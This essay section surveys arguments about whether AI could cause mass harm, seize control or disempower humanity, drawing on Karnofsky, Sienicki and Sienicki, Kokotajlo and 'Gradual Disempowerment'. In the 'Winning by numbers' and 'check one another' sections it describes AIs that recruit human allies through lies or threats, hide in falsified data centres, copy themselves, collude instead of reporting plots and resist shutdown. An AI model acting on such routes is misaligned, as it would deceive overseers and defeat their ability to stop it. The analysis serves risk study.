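A reader of Ball's essay objected that seizing power takes less ability than he assumes, and doesn't require predicting where every lake will form. The reader asked him to imagine an economy in which billions of robots do the physical work and AIs do all the paid thinking, and added that even building the machines that print the most advanced chips takes only human ability, since people do it now. But the reader conceded that a takeover is unlikely before AIs can do all this work, because they couldn't look after themselves afterwards.

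Ball assumes that his obstacles will stay in place but doesn't defend the assumption. He imagines a future version of Anthropic's AI, Claude, so embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that life without it is hard to picture. He raises this as a difficulty for training its successor, but an AI in that position would already manage a lot of capital, know many secrets and do much of the checking. His critics' argument also has a gap, because an AI can be better than people at every task and still be weaker than people together with everything they own and every other AI they use. The critics assume that the machines in an automated economy would act together, and that people would keep handing over control after the first serious warnings. Ball is more convincing about the next few years, while his critics are more convincing about an economy that is already automated.

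### From mass harm to extinction

Nielsen (2024) argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that the amount of power an AI gives its user or itself matters most. A perfectly obedient AI could do enormous damage if it worked for a doomsday cult. Disasters vary widely in how much power they require and in which limits hinder them.

| Outcome | What it takes | Limits most likely to stop it |
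|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | One weapon and one chance to use it | Scarce materials, practical skill, medical defences |
| Disabling a state | Breaking many essential services at once | Repair crews, manual controls, separate backups |
| Seizing one state | Obedient soldiers and officials, or machines to replace them | People who refuse, foreign opposition |
| Permanent control of the world | Defeating every rival and preventing any recovery | Balancing, the cost of occupation, disloyal copies |
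| Extinction | Reaching every surviving group of people | Distance, adaptation, the AI's own need for workers |

A group can cause mass harm without ruling anyone. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures that a small group with an ordinary education could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today, but he expects that people will eventually find some and that superintelligence would speed up the search. Alliances offer little protection against such attacks, because the damage comes before anyone can react. The need for practical skill has protected people more. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill nearly everyone on Earth and had money and trained chemists, yet its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. An AI that helped such a group correct its mistakes would weaken this protection.

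Disabling a state takes more power, because people repair the damage. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. A more automated grid might not have crews to do this.

Seizing a state depends on obedience. Roughly half of the coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 succeeded. The plotters faced all of Ball's obstacles and were not superintelligent, but many of them held army commands. Other attempts failed because people refused to take part. In August 1991, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the coup collapsed within three days. Robot soldiers would refuse such an order only if someone had designed them to.

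The bounded side's arguments are strongest when applied to permanent control of the world, since the ruler has to stay ahead of every rival indefinitely. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence, because people's failure to regain control after 50 years wouldn't prove they never could.

They similarly argue that showing AI could wreck civilisation does not show it could kill everyone, because people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. A disaster that killed 99.9 per cent of eight billion people would leave eight million, which is within the range of estimates for the world's population when farming began. An AI that needed people to run its power stations would also have a strong reason not to kill them. That reason disappears once the AI has enough robots to do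 their work, and it does not apply to a human attacker who doesn't care about surviving.

An AI that already controlled the world could also cause human extinction without attacking anyone, just as fishing killed off the baiji, a Chinese river dolphin, without targeting it. In that case, the hard part would be gaining control.

### What would have to fail

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a series of barriers that would usually have to fail before a misaligned AI could cause a permanent disaster. Developers would have to train it badly, miss the problem in testing and give it too much access. Companies and governments would have to let it operate anyway, and everyone would have to fail to stop it in time. Finally, the survivors would have to be unable to preserve or rebuild what mattered.

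If each of these six barriers independently has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all six fail is 0.3^6, or about 0.07 per cent. Adding a 5 per cent chance of a single fault that defeats them all raises the total to about 5 per cent, roughly 70 times higher. Such a fault could arise if a company used the same AI model to test new systems, monitor them and direct the response to emergencies. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against treating a large number of safeguards as evidence of safety. Some disasters would also bypass several barriers. For example, a test of obedience would find no fault in the training of an AI that faithfully helps a murderer.

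An off-switch has similar weaknesses. It works well on a known machine in a known building, but less well when many systems share a task, when people have already acted on what the AI told them, or when a hospital has no other way to treat its patients. The hospital's managers still have the legal right to switch the AI off, but they will find it very hard to do so.

### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues that AIs could overpower humanity even if none of them were smarter than a capable person. He assumes that training the first AI able to do any remote worker's job takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30/10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies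 would equal about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money and rent more computers.

The number of copies depends on how much computing power it takes to train the system relative to running each copy. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power, for example because it reasoned at length before acting, there would be three million copies.

To defeat humanity, the AIs would need somewhere to operate where people couldn't shut them down, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies, won over with money, lies or threats, could rent property and servers in their own names. Or the AIs could take over a company's data centre and falsify its records so that it seemed to be working normally. From there they could make money, recruit more allies and build weapons until governments hesitated to attack. Keeping the number of AIs small might not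 prevent this, because one escaped AI could copy itself onto all the computers that nobody was using for AI.

Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the AIs would coordinate against people. He argues that they could win if they did, and leaves for later why they would try.

His assumptions about physical upkeep are easier to check. He suggests that a huge population of AIs might fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground. On chips as efficient as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, each copy would need about 140 watts, including cooling. Three hundred million copies would need about 42 gigawatts, nearly a tenth of average US electricity use, and nobody could hide that. A 40-megawatt site would be much easier to disguise as an ordinary business. It would hold fewer than 300,000 copies, which is still a larger workforce than Google's, and more efficient chips would raise that number.

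The chips would also wear out. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could rely on human infrastructure until it developed something better. This seems right, but until then the AI would need people to keep running that infrastructure. This dependence would protect people from extermination much more than from being ruled by the AI.

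### Would many AIs check one another?

If many companies and governments have powerful AIs, each might stop the others from taking over. Karnofsky doubts this would help people, because he thinks the outcome depends on the combined strength of all AIs compared with that of all humans. This treats the AIs as one side, but an AI that wanted more chips and another that wanted a rare orchid might have as little in common with each other as with us. An AI that helped another to win would also have to trust it to share afterwards, which is a problem Fearon described between states. People could exploit this mistrust by rewarding any AI that exposed a plot.

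But allies don't need to share long-term goals. The Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards wanted very different things, but both wanted to defeat the Aztecs. AIs might similarly all want to remove people's power to shut them down.

There may also be fewer independent AIs than there seem to be. Daniel Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Suppose one of the ten plots a takeover and approaches the other nine. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is 0.8^9, or about 13 per cent. But if similar training makes all nine decide alike, the chance that none reports it is 80 per cent. Companies that train their models on one another's outputs may be making this problem worse.

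AIs could also keep one another in check and still leave people with nothing. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria each refused to let the others grow too strong. In 1772 they preserved this balance by each taking a piece of Poland. By 1795 they had divided up the rest, and Poland didn't become independent again until 1918. AIs could similarly maintain a balance of power by peacefully dividing the world's electricity among themselves.

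### When competition does the damage

Sienicki and Sienicki give a formula for the chance of a permanent disaster that includes quieter routes:

P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent disaster without a catastrophe)

Here *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss if a catastrophe happens. With invented figures of 10 per cent for a catastrophe, 95 per cent for *Q* and 3 per cent for the last term, the total is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 per cent. Someone who looked only for dramatic attacks would miss the last term, which is six-sevenths of this total.

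Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known quieter route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people reasonably well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply because the systems can't work without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never had to live without it.

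Competition could remove people from decisions. Suppose two insurers have staff who review every claim, and each earns £10 million a year. If one lets an AI decide claims instead, it can cut its prices and earn £14 million, while its rival earns £4 million. If both do so, customers get most of the savings and each insurer earns £8 million. Each insurer earns more by handing over the decisions, whatever its rival does, so both end up with £8 million. An insurer that went back to human review alone would then earn only £4 million. This equilibrium removes people from the decisions, whereas the one between AI prosecutors and AI defence lawyers in Grace's example left outcomes almost unchanged.

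Similar choices across the economy would shift income away from workers, who get about 60 per cent of it in the United States today. Firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer people could do those jobs if anyone later wanted humans in them again. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies that grew rich from AI would spend some of the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still.

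In relative disempowerment, one of two stages that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, people may live comfortably while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose people start with 90 per cent of all income and AIs direct the other 10 per cent for their own operations. People's income grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI-directed income by 20 per cent. After 30 years, people have 2.4 times their original income, but only about 8 per cent of the total.

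Absolute disempowerment begins when people can no longer afford necessities. In the same example, total income grows 26-fold. If land prices rise as fast, people's income buys less than a tenth as much land as it did at the start, even though their measured income is higher. Growing food takes land, so food could become expensive too.

No AI in this scenario has to be very powerful, disobey anyone or want to harm people. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI do what its developers intend would not be enough to prevent the catastrophe. The losses expected from open conflict wouldn't prevent it either, because nobody fights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as an unintentional risk that no single event causes. Much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people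 can meet their basic needs.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone resists. Real people form movements, change laws and refuse to use things they dislike. They also react to what they expect. Customers who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause upheaval long before AI was capable of taking control, and that upheaval could send events in a very different direction.

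This is a good objection to treating the slide as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect increasingly wealthy companies to overcome it. Much depends on when people resist, because their leverage comes partly from being needed. British coal miners won a large pay rise in 1972 after their strike caused power cuts. When they struck again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal and burned more oil, and after a year the miners went back to work without a deal. Resistance to AI would probably work best while companies and governments still needed most people's labour.

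Another reply is that people could live on the profits of the AIs they own, or on taxes on those profits. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could keep people well off. If it worked for only a few owners, it would concentrate human power to an extreme degree, which would be bad for everyone else but different from humanity losing control. But competition would also affect the owners. Those who spent their profits on themselves, or often overruled their AIs, would see their wealth grow more slowly than those who reinvested everything and let their AIs make the decisions. Competition from Patel's automated firms would put the same pressure on any owner who wanted to keep a say in decisions.

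Sienicki and Sienicki add that handing over decisions isn't in itself permanent disempowerment, since people can often take back work they delegate. The loss becomes permanent only if every realistic way of taking decisions back disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that this must happen. But a legal right to take decisions back is little use if nobody remembers how to make them. A hospital or power company could test whether it can still make its own decisions by running for a few days without its AI systems.
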